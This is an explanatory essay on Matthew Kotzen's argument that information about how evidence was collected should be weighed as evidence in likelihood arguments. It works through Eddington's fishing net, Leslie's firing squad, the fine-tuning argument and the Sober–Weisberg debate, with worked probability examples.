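# Kotzen on when observation selection effects undermine likelihood arguments

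## Likelihood arguments and biased ways of collecting evidence

In *Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (2012), Matthew Kotzen, a philosopher at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, asks how a reasoner should use information about the way evidence was collected. Everyone agrees that this information matters. For example, a pollster who asks people to predict the next election will hear different answers in a Conservative area than in a Liberal one, and has to allow for that before drawing conclusions. But people disagree about how to allow for it. One common approach takes the facts about how the evidence was collected as given, then compares the hypotheses. Kotzen thinks this is a mistake and that a reasoner should weigh those facts as evidence, together with the evidence collected.

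Kotzen's main application is the fine-tuning argument, which infers a designer of the universe from the fact that the constants of physics permit life. A popular reply is that living beings could never have observed constants that rule out life. This reply appeals to an observation selection effect, a bias in the evidence that comes from the method of observation or from the conditions an observer needs to exist. Kotzen argues that the reply fails, but not that the fine-tuning argument succeeds.

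### Likelihoods

The likelihood of a hypothesis H is the probability of the evidence E given H, written P(E | H). It can differ greatly from P(H | E), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Suppose someone draws the seven of clubs from an ordinary-looking deck. The hypothesis that all fifty-two cards are sevens of clubs has the highest possible likelihood, because it gives that draw a probability of 1, but it is still very improbable after the draw.

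What the draw does is favour the silly hypothesis over the ordinary one by a factor of 52, since an ordinary deck gives the seven of clubs a probability of 1/52. That factor is the likelihood ratio, P(E | H1) divided by P(E | H2). Bayes' theorem gives it its role:

odds of H1 against H2 after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

If the odds against a trick deck were a million to one before the draw, they are still about 19,000 to one after it. A likelihood argument concerns only the likelihood ratio. In its simplest form, the principle is that E favours H1 over H2 if and only if P(E | H1) is greater than P(E | H2). Kotzen assumes the core idea, as do nearly all Bayesians (who treat degrees of belief as probabilities and revise them by the theorem above) and likelihoodists (who compare likelihoods without putting odds on the hypotheses beforehand). His proposed amendment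 to the formula concerns where to include information about how the evidence was collected.

Kotzen also treats P(E | H) as the objective probability that E would happen if H is true, regardless of what anybody now knows. In his example, a woman named Mary has won the lottery three times in a row, and the question is whether the lottery was fair or rigged for her. The wins are obviously evidence of rigging. But someone who already knows about them is certain they happened, even while supposing the lottery to be fair. If we used that person's present degree of belief, both likelihoods would be 1 and the wins would favour neither hypothesis. The right likelihood for the fair-lottery hypothesis is the chance Mary had of winning three times in a fair lottery, which is one in a million million million if her chance in each draw was one in a million.

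Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence, and a person's own existence is about the worst case, because nobody ever learns it as new information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*, another treatment is to ask what a hypothetical reasoner would believe without yet knowing that the universe permits life. Bradley Monton, a philosopher who favours this treatment, admits that it is bizarre in one respect, because the reasoner would have to be unaware of being alive. Kotzen's objective reading avoids that oddity, though he notes that some philosophers, including Monton, do not think the problem can be avoided so easily.

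### The requirement of total evidence

A true statement of the evidence can mislead by leaving out something relevant. Kotzen imagines that a snake is slithering toward him. Snakes often harm people, so this is some evidence that he is about to die. But he also knows that it is a corn snake, and corn snakes do not hurt people. Under the requirement of total evidence, he must reason from the strongest statement of the evidence available, which here is that a corn snake is slithering toward him.

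The same requirement covers facts about how the evidence was collected. The standard illustration comes from the astronomer Arthur Stanley Eddington's *The Philosophy of Physical Science* (1939). A student of fish casts a net into the sea, examines the catch and announces that no sea creature is less than two inches long. An onlooker objects that there are plenty of smaller ones, but the net cannot hold them. The fish expert replies, "what my net can't catch isn't a fish." Eddington used the story to argue that some general laws of physics may reflect the observers' equipment, so that one could discover them by examining that equipment. Later writers on evidence use the example mostly without its point about physics.

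Kotzen simplifies the story to a single fish. A pond holds either mostly large fish or mostly small ones, and the net catches exactly one fish per throw. Kotzen gives no figures, but suppose that 80% of the fish are large on the first hypothesis and 20% on the second. The fisherman throws the net and catches a large fish.

If the net has a fine mesh and catches fish of any size, the catch had a probability of 0.8 on the first hypothesis and 0.2 on the second. The likelihood ratio is 4 to 1 in favour of the first hypothesis, that most of the fish in the pond are large. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally probable should now give the first a probability of 80%.

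Now the fisherman sees that the holes in the net are too big to hold a small fish. The net always catches something and can't catch anything small, so he was certain to catch a large fish on either hypothesis. Both likelihoods are 1, the ratio is 1 to 1, and someone who began at even odds should stay there. Keeping the figure of 4 to 1 after noticing the holes would repeat the corn-snake mistake.

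There is a natural way to turn this into a rule. Let I stand for the process information, which is what the reasoner knows about how the evidence arrived; in the pond, I is the size of the holes. The calculation just now assumed I on both sides and asked how probable the catch was, given each hypothesis and I together. In general terms:

E favours H1 over H2 if and only if P(E | H1 and I) is greater than P(E | H2 and I)

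Kotzen calls this principle LP*, but "the conditional rule" is easier to remember. It gives the right ratio for both nets, 4 to 1 when I is "the mesh is fine" and 1 to 1 when I is "the holes are too big for small fish". Kotzen suggests that people often implicitly take the rule to be the lesson of Eddington's story, and he finds it in the work of the philosophers Elliott Sober and Jonathan Weisberg, who disagree about what I should contain.

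### Fine-tuning and the anthropic objection

Physicists have found that life seems to require several features of the universe to have values within certain limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists examples. If the strong nuclear force had been more than about 50% stronger relative to electromagnetism, nearly all the hydrogen would have burned in the very early universe. The density of the early universe varied slightly, by roughly two parts in 100,000. If it had varied by a tenth of that, gravity could not have gathered matter into galaxies and stars. How narrow the limits are is disputed. In a 2019 review, the physicist Fred Adams judged the habitable range to be quite considerable and warned against calling the tuning extreme. "Fine-tuned" in this sense means only that life depends sensitively on the values, and leaves open whether anyone tuned them.

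The fine-tuning argument adds a comparison of likelihoods. Let E be the fact that the constants have life-permitting values, D the hypothesis that an intelligent designer set them, and C the hypothesis that mindless natural processes did. Kotzen's version of the argument is as follows.

1. P(E | C) is very low, because life-permitting values make up a tiny part of the values that the constants could have had.
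2. P(E | D) is higher than that, because life is the kind of thing a designer might well aim at.
3. By the simple likelihood principle, E therefore favours D over C.

The second premise can be true even if a designer is unlikely to want life. If the probability of life-permitting constants were one in a trillion given chance and one in a billion given a designer, the evidence would still favour the designer by a factor of a thousand.

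The first premise is harder to make precise. There are infinitely many possible values both inside and outside the life-permitting range, so "a tiny part" cannot be defined by counting them. Kotzen says that there must be some suitable way of measuring the possibilities, and compares this to a claim most people would grant, that in the vast majority of possible worlds the number of grains of sand is not an exact multiple of a billion. This is reasonable, but the constants of physics, unlike a lottery, have no known odds, and philosophers still argue about what sort of probability could apply to them.

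An anthropic objector can set that difficulty aside and grant both premises, because the objection is to the step from them to the conclusion. The objector says that the requirement of total evidence obliges us to take into account what we know about the process of observation, including that we are here observing. Let I be "I am around at this moment to make observations", and apply the conditional rule. P(E | D and I) and P(E | C and I) are both 1, because an observer who exists is certain to find constants that permit observers. The ratio is therefore 1 to 1, exactly as with the wide-holed net, since our existence keeps us from observing a lifeless universe just as the net's wide holes keep it from catching small fish.

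The idea is much older than the notation. John Leslie, in *Universes* (1989), traces it to Baron d'Holbach, who wrote in 1772 that to wonder at the order of nature is to be surprised at one's own existence, which he plainly thought absurd. Leslie also finds the idea in a Sherlock Holmes story, where Holmes looks for signs of a benevolent Providence in a rose rather than in food or desires, because nobody could exist without those.

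### The firing squad

Leslie thought the objection far too quick, and his best-known reply to it is a story. Fifty sharpshooters take aim at a condemned man, fire, and all miss. He could shrug and say that if they had not all missed he would not be there to consider the matter. Leslie holds that this will not do. The man should conclude that he is popular with the sharpshooters, unless perhaps a vast number of firing squads are at work and he is one of the very few survivors. (Leslie includes the second possibility because he thinks that fine-tuning supports either God or a multitude of universes. Kotzen sets the many universes aside as a separate and more complicated question.)

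In Kotzen's retelling, the prisoner compares two hypotheses, that the shooters meant to miss and that they fired at random in his general direction. If they meant to miss, his survival was close to certain. If they fired at random, and each shot had, say, an even chance of killing him, he would survive all fifty about once in a thousand trillion times. The simple likelihood principle overwhelmingly favours the deliberate miss, which is surely what a sane prisoner would believe.

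Under the conditional rule, however, he learns nothing about the shooters' intentions from being alive. He is around a moment after the shooting to make observations and, as in the fine-tuning case, this is a fact about his process of observation. Given that fact, he was certain to observe that he is alive, whatever the shooters intended, so both likelihoods are 1. This is very hard to accept, because it implies that if the same squad were due back the next morning, he should be exactly as frightened as he was the first time.

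Leslie gives other similar cases. A soldier whose trench has just taken a direct hit from an artillery shell may well find it curious that he is alive. Someone who recovers from a snake bite should not calmly accept that such bites kill all but one victim in a billion. Leslie grants that the soldier's ability to ask whether to be surprised unsurprisingly implies that he is alive, "but this ability is itself a surprising one."

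Leslie also describes a case in which no observer exists before the risky event. It bears on the objection that the prisoner and the soldier existed before their ordeals, whereas nobody existed before the constants were settled. A mad scientist keeps a frozen, fertilized ovum and fishes with an apparatus that can catch only a fish 23.2576 inches long. If she catches one, she lets the ovum become a child; if not, she destroys it. Years later she tells the child that there was one ovum and that she fished for it once, for ten seconds. Leslie says that the child should refuse to believe her, and that it is no answer to say that without such luck there would be no child to wonder about it. The intuition is perhaps weaker than in the firing squad case, but it supports the same conclusion.

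The two remaining examples seem equally clear but support opposite conclusions. The fisherman knows that his net could only have brought up a large fish, so catching one is no longer evidence. The prisoner knows that he could only have observed his own survival, yet his survival still seems to be evidence. The simple principle, which ignores the holes in the net, gives the right answer only for the firing squad, while the conditional rule gives it only for the net. Fine-tuning resembles both cases. An observer cannot find a lifeless universe, just as the wide-holed net cannot hold a small fish, but the observer, like the prisoner, would not be there if things had gone the other way.

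## Kotzen's rule for information about how evidence was collected

After raising three objections to the conditional rule, Kotzen bases his own rule on a difference between the net and firing squad cases that the conditional rule leaves out. The size of the net's holes is unrelated to which fish live in the pond, but whether the prisoner is alive depends heavily on what the shooters intended.

### How much to assume

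The conditional rule assumes the process information, I, on both sides of the comparison. By the requirement of total evidence, that information should include everything the fisherman knows about how he got his fish. Kotzen points out that this includes the fact that the process ended with a large fish in the net.

In the fine-mesh example, the catch favoured "mostly large fish" by 4 to 1. The conditional rule gives that figure if I is only "the mesh is fine". If I is "the mesh is fine and the throw brought up a large fish", both likelihoods are 1, because I already includes the catch. The catch then favours neither hypothesis, although the pond, the net and the fish are the same as before. Whenever I entails E, P(E | H and I) is 1 for every hypothesis, so if I could always include the evidence, no observation would favour one hypothesis over another.

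A defender of the conditional rule therefore has to say which facts belong in I, and justify that choice with some reason other than that the rule would otherwise fail. Kotzen calls this the line-drawing problem. Sober and Weisberg each offer an answer, but Kotzen doesn't choose between them because he thinks the debate is misguided.

One could try admitting only facts that were already true before the throw, which would include the mesh but exclude the catch. But the anthropic objector could not use this restriction, because their I, "I am around at this moment to make observations", is a fact about how things turned out. The line-drawing problem is perhaps not fatal on its own, since many sound rules take some judgement to apply. But it shows that the conditional rule can give any answer between "strong evidence" and "none" for the same catch, depending on which facts one includes in I,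 and the rule does not settle that choice.

### The embryo in the petri dish

Kotzen's second objection is that the conditional rule gives the wrong verdict on the firing squad. A defender of the rule might dismiss this case because the prisoner existed before he faced the squad, so Kotzen adds a case that, like Leslie's story of the frozen ovum, is about coming to exist.

In one of Kotzen's examples, doctors put the egg that became him in a petri dish just after it was fertilized. Nobody knows whether they then stored it carefully or threw it around the lab at random, which would very likely have damaged it seriously. Kotzen finds it intuitive that his existence, well after his birth, is evidence that the doctors were careful. The conditional rule implies that it isn't evidence, for the same reason that the prisoner's survival isn't.

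The case does not quite match the fine-tuning argument, because no egg existed before the constants took their values. In this case there was an egg, so someone who thinks that a person begins as a fertilized egg could say that Kotzen survived an ordeal after all.

Kotzen allows that a defender can reject these intuitions, but he thinks doing so has a serious drawback. If I always includes the fact that the reasoner exists, then a person's own existence can never be evidence, for that person, for or against anything. To take an example outside cosmology, suppose a woman's grandmother took a drug as a girl, and the drug was either harmless or left nearly everyone who took it sterile. It would be strange to forbid the woman to treat her own existence as evidence that the drug was harmless, but the conditional rule does so.

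### An assistant who chooses the net

Kotzen's third objection uses an example in which no observer's existence is in doubt. He returns to the pond example and adds a research assistant who knows which fish are in the pond. The assistant wants the fisherman to catch a fish of whichever kind is in the majority, so he makes sure that the fisherman uses the net with large holes if most of the fish are large, and the net with small holes if most are small. The fisherman knows all this about the assistant.

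The assistant brings the coarse net and the fisherman catches a large fish. By the conditional rule, the catch is no evidence that most of the fish are large, because a coarse net was certain to bring up a large fish from either pond. Kotzen calls this a very bad argument, and it is hard to disagree. The fisherman could have worked out what was in the pond from the net before he threw it. Restricting I to facts from before the throw does not help, since the net was already in his hand.

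The problem for the conditional rule is that the probability of I depends on which hypothesis is true. The coarse net makes the catch uninformative, but the assistant would probably not have brought that net if most of the fish were small. The conditional rule uses the net to discount the catch but ignores the evidence the net itself provides about the size of the fish. The firing squad case has the same structure, because the prisoner is much more likely to survive if the shooters meant to miss.

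### The joint rule

Kotzen's remedy is to stop assuming I and to count it as evidence. On his proposal, the fact that E came from a process with the features in I favours H1 over H2 if and only if

P(E | H1 and I) × P(I | H1) is greater than P(E | H2 and I) × P(I | H2)

Kotzen calls this LP**. "The joint rule" is a better name for it, because each of the two products is the probability of E and I together. The proof uses only the definition of conditional probability:

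1. P(E | H and I) = P(E and H and I) / P(H and I)
2. P(I | H) = P(H and I) / P(H)
3. When we multiply the two, P(H and I) cancels and leaves P(E and H and I) / P(H).
4. By the same definition, this is P(E and I | H).

So a shorter form of the rule is to compare P(E and I | H1) with P(E and I | H2). The notation differs from that of the conditional rule only in that I moves from the right of the bar, where we put what we assume, to the left, where we put what we are weighing.

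A referee for the journal suggested to Kotzen a further reason for the move. What a reasoner wants in the end is the probability of each hypothesis given all the evidence, and if I is part of the evidence, Bayes' theorem gives

odds of H1 against H2 after E and I = [P(E and I | H1) / P(E and I | H2)] × odds before either

The conditional rule's ratio also appears in the theorem, but there it multiplies odds that have already been updated on I. A fisherman who started at even odds should have moved a long way toward "mostly large" when he saw which net the assistant was carrying. If he instead multiplies the conditional ratio by his original even odds, he leaves out relevant evidence. The requirement of total evidence, which the anthropic objector relied on, therefore counts against the conditional rule. This argument does not depend on intuitions about prisoners or embryos.

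An earlier paper than Kotzen's, *Bayesian considerations on the multiverse explanation of cosmic fine-tuning* (2008), takes a similar view. It also uses Leslie's prisoner, and it holds that information about observability "enters the comparison as data, not merely as a constraint".

### When a selection effect leaves no evidence

Dividing one product by the other splits the likelihood ratio into two factors:

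P(E and I | H1) / P(E and I | H2) = [P(E | H1 and I) / P(E | H2 and I)] × [P(I | H1) / P(I | H2)]

The left-hand bracket measures the evidence that E adds for someone who already knows I, and the right-hand bracket measures the evidence that I provides by itself. The conditional rule contains only the left-hand bracket.

In Kotzen's example, the assistant always brings the net that matches the fish, so a coarse net would show that most of them are large. Suppose instead that the assistant brings the coarse net with probability 0.9 if most of the fish are large and 0.1 if most are small. These figures are illustrative, since Kotzen gives none. A coarse net was certain to bring up a large fish, so the catch adds no further evidence, but the choice of net favours "mostly large" by 9 to 1. A fisherman who began at even odds should now be 90% confident that most of the fish are large.

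Now suppose the assistant wants to mislead. He brings the coarse net with probability 0.1 if most of the fish are large and 0.9 if most are small. The fisherman again has a large fish from a coarse net, but he should now favour "mostly small" by 9 to 1.

In the firing squad case, suppose the prisoner has a 0.99 chance of surviving if the shooters meant to miss and a 0.001 chance if they fired at random. The left-hand bracket is again 1. The right-hand bracket is 0.99 / 0.001, so his survival favours a deliberate miss over random firing by 990 to 1.

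The table compares these cases with the nets used without an assistant. It also includes a case where the assistant brings the matching net 80% of the time but has brought the fine one on this occasion. Ratios above 1 favour the hypothesis that most of the fish are large or, in the prisoner's case, that the miss was deliberate.

| Case | What E adds given I | What I shows by itself | Joint ratio |
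|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse net, no assistant | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fine net, no assistant | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Coarse net, helpful assistant | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Coarse net, contrary assistant | 1 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Fine net, assistant right 80% of the time | 4 | 1/4 | 1 |
| Firing squad | 1 | 990 | 990 |

The two rules give the same ratio exactly when I is equally probable on both hypotheses. The conditional rule looked right for Eddington's net because nobody had chosen the net with the pond in mind. A selection effect leaves no evidence for either hypothesis when the joint ratio is 1. A method of observation that guaranteed E does not ensure this, because I may still favour one hypothesis. The left-hand bracket does not have to be 1 either. The assistant's choice of a fine net supports small fish exactly as strongly as the catch supports large ones, so the fisherman should stay at even odds.

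Statisticians call information of the harmless kind ancillary, meaning that it is a function of the data whose distribution does not depend on the model's parameters. *Ancillary Statistics* (Ghosh, Reid and Fraser 2010) describes the concept as one of R. A. Fisher's fundamental contributions to statistical inference. Fisher argued for taking such information as given when drawing conclusions from the rest of the data. The fisherman's choice of net is ancillary if he makes it by tossing a coin, but not if a knowledgeable assistant chooses for him. The conditional rule in effect extends Fisher's practice to information that is not ancillary.

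The joint rule does require more information. A fisherman who knows the size of the holes but doesn't know how his assistant chooses nets can calculate the left-hand bracket but not the right-hand one. Using the conditional rule instead wouldn't solve this problem, because that amounts to assuming that the right-hand bracket equals 1.

### Including too much and too little

The line-drawing problem disappears under the joint rule. Suppose the information I already contains E, so that I is "E and J", where J is whatever else the fisherman knows about the process. Then P(E and I | H) is P(E and E and J | H), which equals P(E and J | H) because repeating E does not change the probability.

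If the net is fine and I includes "a large fish came up" along with the mesh, the left-hand bracket falls from 4 to 1, as it did under the conditional rule. But the right-hand bracket rises from 1 to 4, because a fine net with a large fish in it is four times as probable if most of the fish are large. The evidence isn't lost, since it has moved from the left-hand bracket to the right-hand one.

Leaving out information is still risky, though in practice everyone does it. Ruyant (2024), in *Indexicality, Bayesian background and self-location in fine-tuning arguments for the multiverse*, accepts the requirement of total evidence in principle but observes that people who reason with probabilities concentrate on the evidence they think most relevant and discard almost everything else. He thinks the important question is when they may do so. Under the joint rule, they can leave a further fact J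 out of a likelihood ratio if P(J | E and H) is the same on both hypotheses. This would normally be true of the colour of the net's handle.

The size of the holes does not pass the test, even when a coin toss decides which net the fisherman uses. Before he looks at the net, the probability of catching a large fish is 0.9 if most of the fish are large (half of 1 plus half of 0.8) and 0.6 if most are small (half of 1 plus half of 0.2). The catch therefore favours "mostly large" by 3 to 2. He then sees that the net is coarse. Given a large fish, the probability of a coarse net is 5/9 if most of the fish are large and 5/6 if most are small, so this discovery favours "mostly small" by 3 to 2 and cancels the evidence from the catch. The choice of net was independent of the mix of fish in the pond before the throw, but the two are dependent given that he caught a large fish.

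### Whether the net or the catch is the evidence

Kotzen considers an objection about the research assistant case, and credits Elliott Sober with helpful discussion of it. The conditional rule concerns when E is evidence. According to the objection, the real evidence in this case is the net, not the fish, so the rule correctly implies that the fish doesn't favour any hypothesis.

Kotzen doubts that anyone can cleanly separate the effect of E from the effect of I when the two are correlated. But he mainly replies by granting that once the fisherman knows about the net, the fish is no further evidence. Kotzen says that I blocks the effect of E by a kind of preemption, because I is itself evidence for the same hypothesis. He thinks the same thing happens in the firing squad case. He cares about whether the reasoner should be more confident after learning E through a process with the features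 in I, regardless of whether E or I accounts for the increase.

The example of the reliable but fallible assistant, with his probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, shows why it is hard to divide the support between the fish and the net. If the fisherman sees the coarse net first, it favours "mostly large" by 9 to 1, and the fish adds nothing. If he sees the fish first, without noticing the net, the probability of that catch is 0.98 if most of the fish are large and 0.28 if most are small, which favours "mostly large" by 3.5 to 1. Noticing the net then multiplies this by about 2.6, which again gives 9 to 1. The order in which he looks determines whether the fish contributes a factor of 3.5 or nothing, but it doesn't change the total.

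This reply grants that the conditional rule correctly answers a narrower question. Jantzen (2014), in *Piecewise Versus Total Support*, takes a similar view in responding to critics who complain that the likelihood principle gives radically different answers depending on what one labels as background or evidence. Jantzen argues that the ambiguity vanishes once we distinguish two questions about the support that evidence offers, and applies this distinction to the fine-tuning debate. In a 2010 preprint, Jantzen held that the usual practice of assuming all background information conflates the two questions.

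The terms in Jantzen's title fit the two-factor formula. Piecewise support would be the support E adds given I, and total support would be the support E and I provide together. For the coarse net from the helpful assistant, the piecewise ratio is 1 and the total ratio is 9, and the two are consistent. An anthropic objector who shows that E adds nothing given I would also have to show that I is equally probable on both hypotheses to establish that the total evidence favours neither.

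## The dispute between Sober and Weisberg over firing squads and fine-tuning

Before Kotzen's paper, Elliott Sober and Jonathan Weisberg had argued over whether a prisoner can learn anything from surviving a firing squad. Both assume the process information when they compare likelihoods, as the conditional rule requires, and both accept that the prisoner should take into account that the dead can't observe anything. They disagree about how to state that fact, which matters because one formulation makes the prisoner's survival worthless as evidence and another leaves its value as evidence unchanged.

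### Sober's first account

In *The Design Argument* (2004), Sober finds a selection effect in both the firing squad and fine-tuning cases. In each case he takes the observation to be certain on both hypotheses, so comparing likelihoods provides no evidence about the marksmen's intentions or about a designer.

Sober allows the prisoner another way to reach the sensible conclusion. If the prisoner knows that most people who survive firing squads do so because the marksmen meant to miss, he can infer that his own marksmen probably meant to miss too. Nobody has comparable data about universes, so Sober thinks the fine-tuning argument can't be rescued in the same way.

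However, the records only help the prisoner if the likelihoods differ. Suppose they cover 100,000 executions. In 1,000 of them the squad meant to miss and 990 prisoners survived, while in the other 99,000 the squad fired at random and 99 survived, which matches the earlier survival chances of 0.99 and 0.001. Of the 1,089 survivors, about 91% faced a squad that meant to miss, although only 1% of all squads meant to. Survival therefore raises the odds of a deliberate miss from 1:99 to 10:1, a factor of 990, which is the ratio of the two survival chances. By Bayes' theorem, survival can raise the probability of a deliberate miss only if a deliberate miss makes survival more probable, so a prisoner who changes his mind because of the records is relying on the inequality that Sober says he may not use.

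### Weisberg's objections

Weisberg replied in *Firing Squads and Fine-Tuning* (2005). In one of his cases, which he owes to the philosopher Frank Arntzenius, the guns are untested, so there are no records of how often people survive them. According to the engineers' theory, one model kills its target 99% of the time and the other 1% of the time. Someone fires one of the two at you, you don't know which, and you live. It seems obvious that you should now suspect that it was the weaker gun. Sober's 2004 account can't explain why, because it rules out comparing the likelihoods and there are no frequencies to use instead.

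Weisberg also objects that the account treats the prisoner and a bystander differently. A bystander could have seen the prisoner die, so the account implies that the prisoner's survival is evidence of a deliberate miss for the bystander but not for the prisoner. The two could discuss the shooting, agree on every fact about it, and still be obliged to draw different conclusions. Kotzen makes the same objection to the conditional rule. He grants that what is reasonable may sometimes depend on who is reasoning, but doesn't think it does here.

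A defender of Sober could answer that the prisoner and the bystander have different evidence, since only the prisoner was at risk of observing nothing. That is true, but the joint rule, which counts the process information as evidence, can account for this difference without implying that they should disagree. The bystander would have been there to watch either way, so the whole factor of 990 comes from seeing the prisoner alive. The prisoner gets the same factor from his own presence.

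Weisberg's diagnosis is that Sober puts too strong a statement into the background. Compare:

- I will observe that I survive.
- If I observe whether I survive, I will observe that I survive.

Before the shots, the prisoner knows only the conditional statement. It is true even of prisoners who are about to die, since they will observe nothing, so it leaves open whether he will survive. Assuming it under both hypotheses changes neither likelihood. His chance of observing his survival is still 0.99 if the squad means to miss and 0.001 if it fires at random. The statement that he *will* observe his survival is much stronger, because it rules out his death.

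This also explains why the coarse net is different. Kotzen's fisherman can predict, before he throws the net, that he will catch a large fish, but the prisoner cannot predict, before the squad fires, that he will survive. Nor could anyone have predicted, before the constants took their values, that there would be observers. Weisberg concludes that the selection effect does not make fine-tuning uninformative.

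### A thousand survivors

Sober supports his verdict on the prisoner by imagining a gathering of a thousand people who have survived firing squads. Everyone there was bound to be a survivor, so they would be foolish to treat the fact that they are all alive as overwhelming evidence about what firing squads intend. Weisberg does not accept that this counts against the lone prisoner's reasoning.

The joint rule supports Weisberg if the meeting's organiser kept looking until he had found a thousand survivors, and if there had been enough executions for him to succeed whether squads generally mean to miss or generally fire at random. A full room then has the same probability on both hypotheses, so an outsider who looks in learns nothing about squads. Suppose instead that the organiser had picked a thousand prisoners before their executions and all of them had turned up afterwards. If the squads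 shared one policy and the outcomes were otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio would be 990 to the power of 1,000, a number with nearly 3,000 digits.

However, each survivor in the room knows of his own case independently of the organiser's search for survivors. If he would have faced a squad on either hypothesis, his survival still favours a deliberate miss by 990 to 1, though he can't multiply that figure by another 990 for everyone he meets there. So Sober is right about the group, but his point doesn't apply to a prisoner who survives alone.

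### Sober's concession

In *Absence of Evidence and Evidence of Absence* (2009), Sober gives up his earlier verdict on the firing squad and agrees that the prisoner's survival is evidence about the squad. But he still denies that life-permitting constants are evidence of a designer. He separates the two cases by attaching times to the statements involved.

The prisoner was alive when the squad fired, and he can assume this under both hypotheses without assuming that he was alive a minute later, so the likelihoods remain 0.99 and 0.001. Fine-tuning allows no similar assumption. The constants had to permit life before anyone could be alive, so assuming that I was alive at any time, however early, implies that the constants permit life, which makes both likelihoods 1.

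This can also be put in terms of screening off, where one fact screens off a second from a third if, once we know the first, the second makes no difference to the probability of the third. My existence screens off the origin of the constants from my observation that they permit life. The prisoner's being alive when the squad fires does not screen off the marksmen's intentions from his later observation, because those intentions still affect whether he lives to make it.

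This improves on the 2004 account. It gives the right answer about the prisoner, the untested guns and the bystander. It also lets an anthropic objector use only facts that were settled before the observation, since I was alive before I learned anything about the constants of physics.

But the prisoner assumes a fact from before the shooting, while the observer of the constants assumes one from long after the constants were set. If the prisoner instead assumed that he was alive ten seconds after the shooting, he would learn nothing about the squad from observing that he was alive at eleven seconds. Sober would say that the prisoner has an earlier time available and the observer of the constants does not. That is true, but it is not clear why the lack of an earlier time should stop an observation from being evidence.

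Cases in which someone comes into existence challenge this point. The woman whose grandmother took a drug that may have caused sterility is a better test than Kotzen's fertilized egg, since she did not exist in any form when the drug acted. She therefore cannot reason from an earlier time in her life, and any statement that she is alive entails that the drug did not make her grandmother sterile. Sober's treatment of fine-tuning implies that her existence gives her no evidence about whether the drug was harmless. Her doctor could conclude from meeting her that it was harmless, but she could not conclude this from her own existence. This is the same kind of disagreement that Sober's concession removed between the prisoner and the bystander.

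### Kotzen's verdict

Kotzen calls the debate over which facts belong in the process information "misguided", because the line-drawing problem disappears under the joint rule. As he describes it, Sober would include everything about the process of observation, while Weisberg would include only conditionals about what one could not have observed.

Kotzen is a little unfair to Sober. He writes in a footnote to the published paper that Sober does not specifically address whether the process information should include the fact that the process produced E, and that he does not know how Sober solves the line-drawing problem. But Sober discusses putting E into the process in section 6 of his 2009 paper, which Kotzen cites. So Sober had noticed the difficulty, though this does not affect the argument for the joint rule.

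Weisberg anticipated more of Kotzen's position than the word "misguided" suggests. He assumes that the process is independent of the hypotheses, the condition under which the conditional and joint rules agree. He also considers a prisoner who takes "I am checking whether I survived" as known. Finding himself alive then adds no evidence, but the fact that he is checking can be evidence, since only a survivor can check. Kotzen likewise counts the prisoner's presence as evidence.

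For the prisoner, Weisberg's approach and the joint rule give the same number. The dead observe nothing, whatever the marksmen intended, so Weisberg's conditional is certain on both hypotheses and assuming it doesn't change the likelihood ratio. The two approaches give different results when the hypotheses affect what can be observed. When the helpful research assistant brings the coarse net, for example, the conditional is "If I catch a fish, it will have to be large". Assuming it on both hypotheses discards the evidence that the net provides, so the likelihood ratio is 1 instead of 9. Kotzen contributes a rule that still works when Weisberg's independence assumption fails.

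Sober replies that any dependence between the process and the hypotheses is incidental. For him, the question is whether the observation discriminates between the hypotheses once the process is given. In Jantzen's terms, Sober is right about the piecewise support in fine-tuning, but this doesn't settle the total support, which includes whatever my existence contributes.

Here Sober has a further doubt, and it is a better one. He questions whether a designer would make *my* existence more probable. Kotzen says it is "obvious" that I am much likelier to be alive and observing a life-permitting universe if there is a designer than if there is not. Since my existence entails E, the joint rule's ratio is simply P(I | D) / P(I | C), where I is the fact that I exist and am observing, and it can be split up as follows:

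P(I | D) / P(I | C) = [P(E | D) / P(E | C)] × [P(I | E and D) / P(I | E and C)]

The left-hand bracket is the ratio in the original fine-tuning argument, which is 1,000 with the figures used earlier. The right-hand bracket compares how probable my existence is under design and under chance, given that the constants permit life. If the designer chose the constants and left the rest to nature, this ratio may be close to 1. But a designer might have wanted quite different creatures and taken care to get them. If that made my existence more than a thousand times less probable than it would be in a life-permitting universe that arose by chance, my existence would count against the designer.

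"Someone exists" is a weaker statement of the evidence than "I exist", so substituting it is not a good way to avoid this. Kotzen says he has no objection to the statistician Radford Neal's principle that one should take account of all one's evidence, down to being a human with a specific set of memories. He therefore needs some reason to think that the right-hand bracket is not tiny. There probably is one, because it is hard to see why a designer would be so strongly biased against the people who actually exist, but "obvious" is too strong.

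This doubt does not save the anthropic objection, which was supposed to work even if a designer makes life-permitting constants more probable. A critic who relies on the right-hand bracket is asking what a designer would be likely to make, rather than appealing to what observers could have found. That question is reasonable, but it concerns the designer hypothesis, not a bias in the evidence. On the narrower issue, Kotzen is right that the selection effect alone does not show that the total evidence favours neither hypothesis.

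### Later reactions

The dispute remains unresolved. Hawthorne and Isaacs (2017), in *Misapprehensions about the Fine-Tuning Argument*, call the fine-tuning argument legitimate and attribute various misgivings about it to misunderstandings. Sober seems to have kept his position on fine-tuning. According to a reader's summary in an online forum thread, *Does probability refute evolution?*, he still uses the selection effect against fine-tuning in his later book on design arguments and denies that the firing squad is a good reply.

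Fumagalli (2025), in *The Universe's Fine‑Tuning Does Call for Explanation*, rejects the objection and cites both Kotzen and Weisberg in support. But his evidence differs from Kotzen's E, which is the fact that the constants permit life and is entailed by our existence. Fumagalli's evidence is the discovery that only a very narrow range of values would permit life. Our existence does not entail this, because physicists could have found that a wide range would. He quotes Sober himself, in 2019, as saying that selection effects do not undermine this observation.

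That avoids the selection effect but leaves open whether the narrowness of the range is evidence for anything. Weisberg, who had defended fine-tuning against Sober in 2005, argued in *A Note on Design* (2010) that it is not. On Fumagalli's account of the argument, once we know that intelligent life exists, learning that it depends on fine-tuning gives us no further evidence about whether it arose by chance. Fumagalli replies that life was always more probable given the alternatives to chance than given chance, and that the narrowness of the range increases the difference.

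An example shows where Sober and Weisberg disagree. Suppose that the range of life-permitting constants is equally likely to be narrow or wide, with or without a designer. A designer produces life-permitting constants half the time in either case. Chance produces them half the time if the range is wide but only once in a thousand times if it is narrow. The existence of life then favours a designer over chance by about 2 to 1. Life together with a narrow range favours a designer by 500 to 1, so discovering that the range is narrow multiplies the ratio by about 250.

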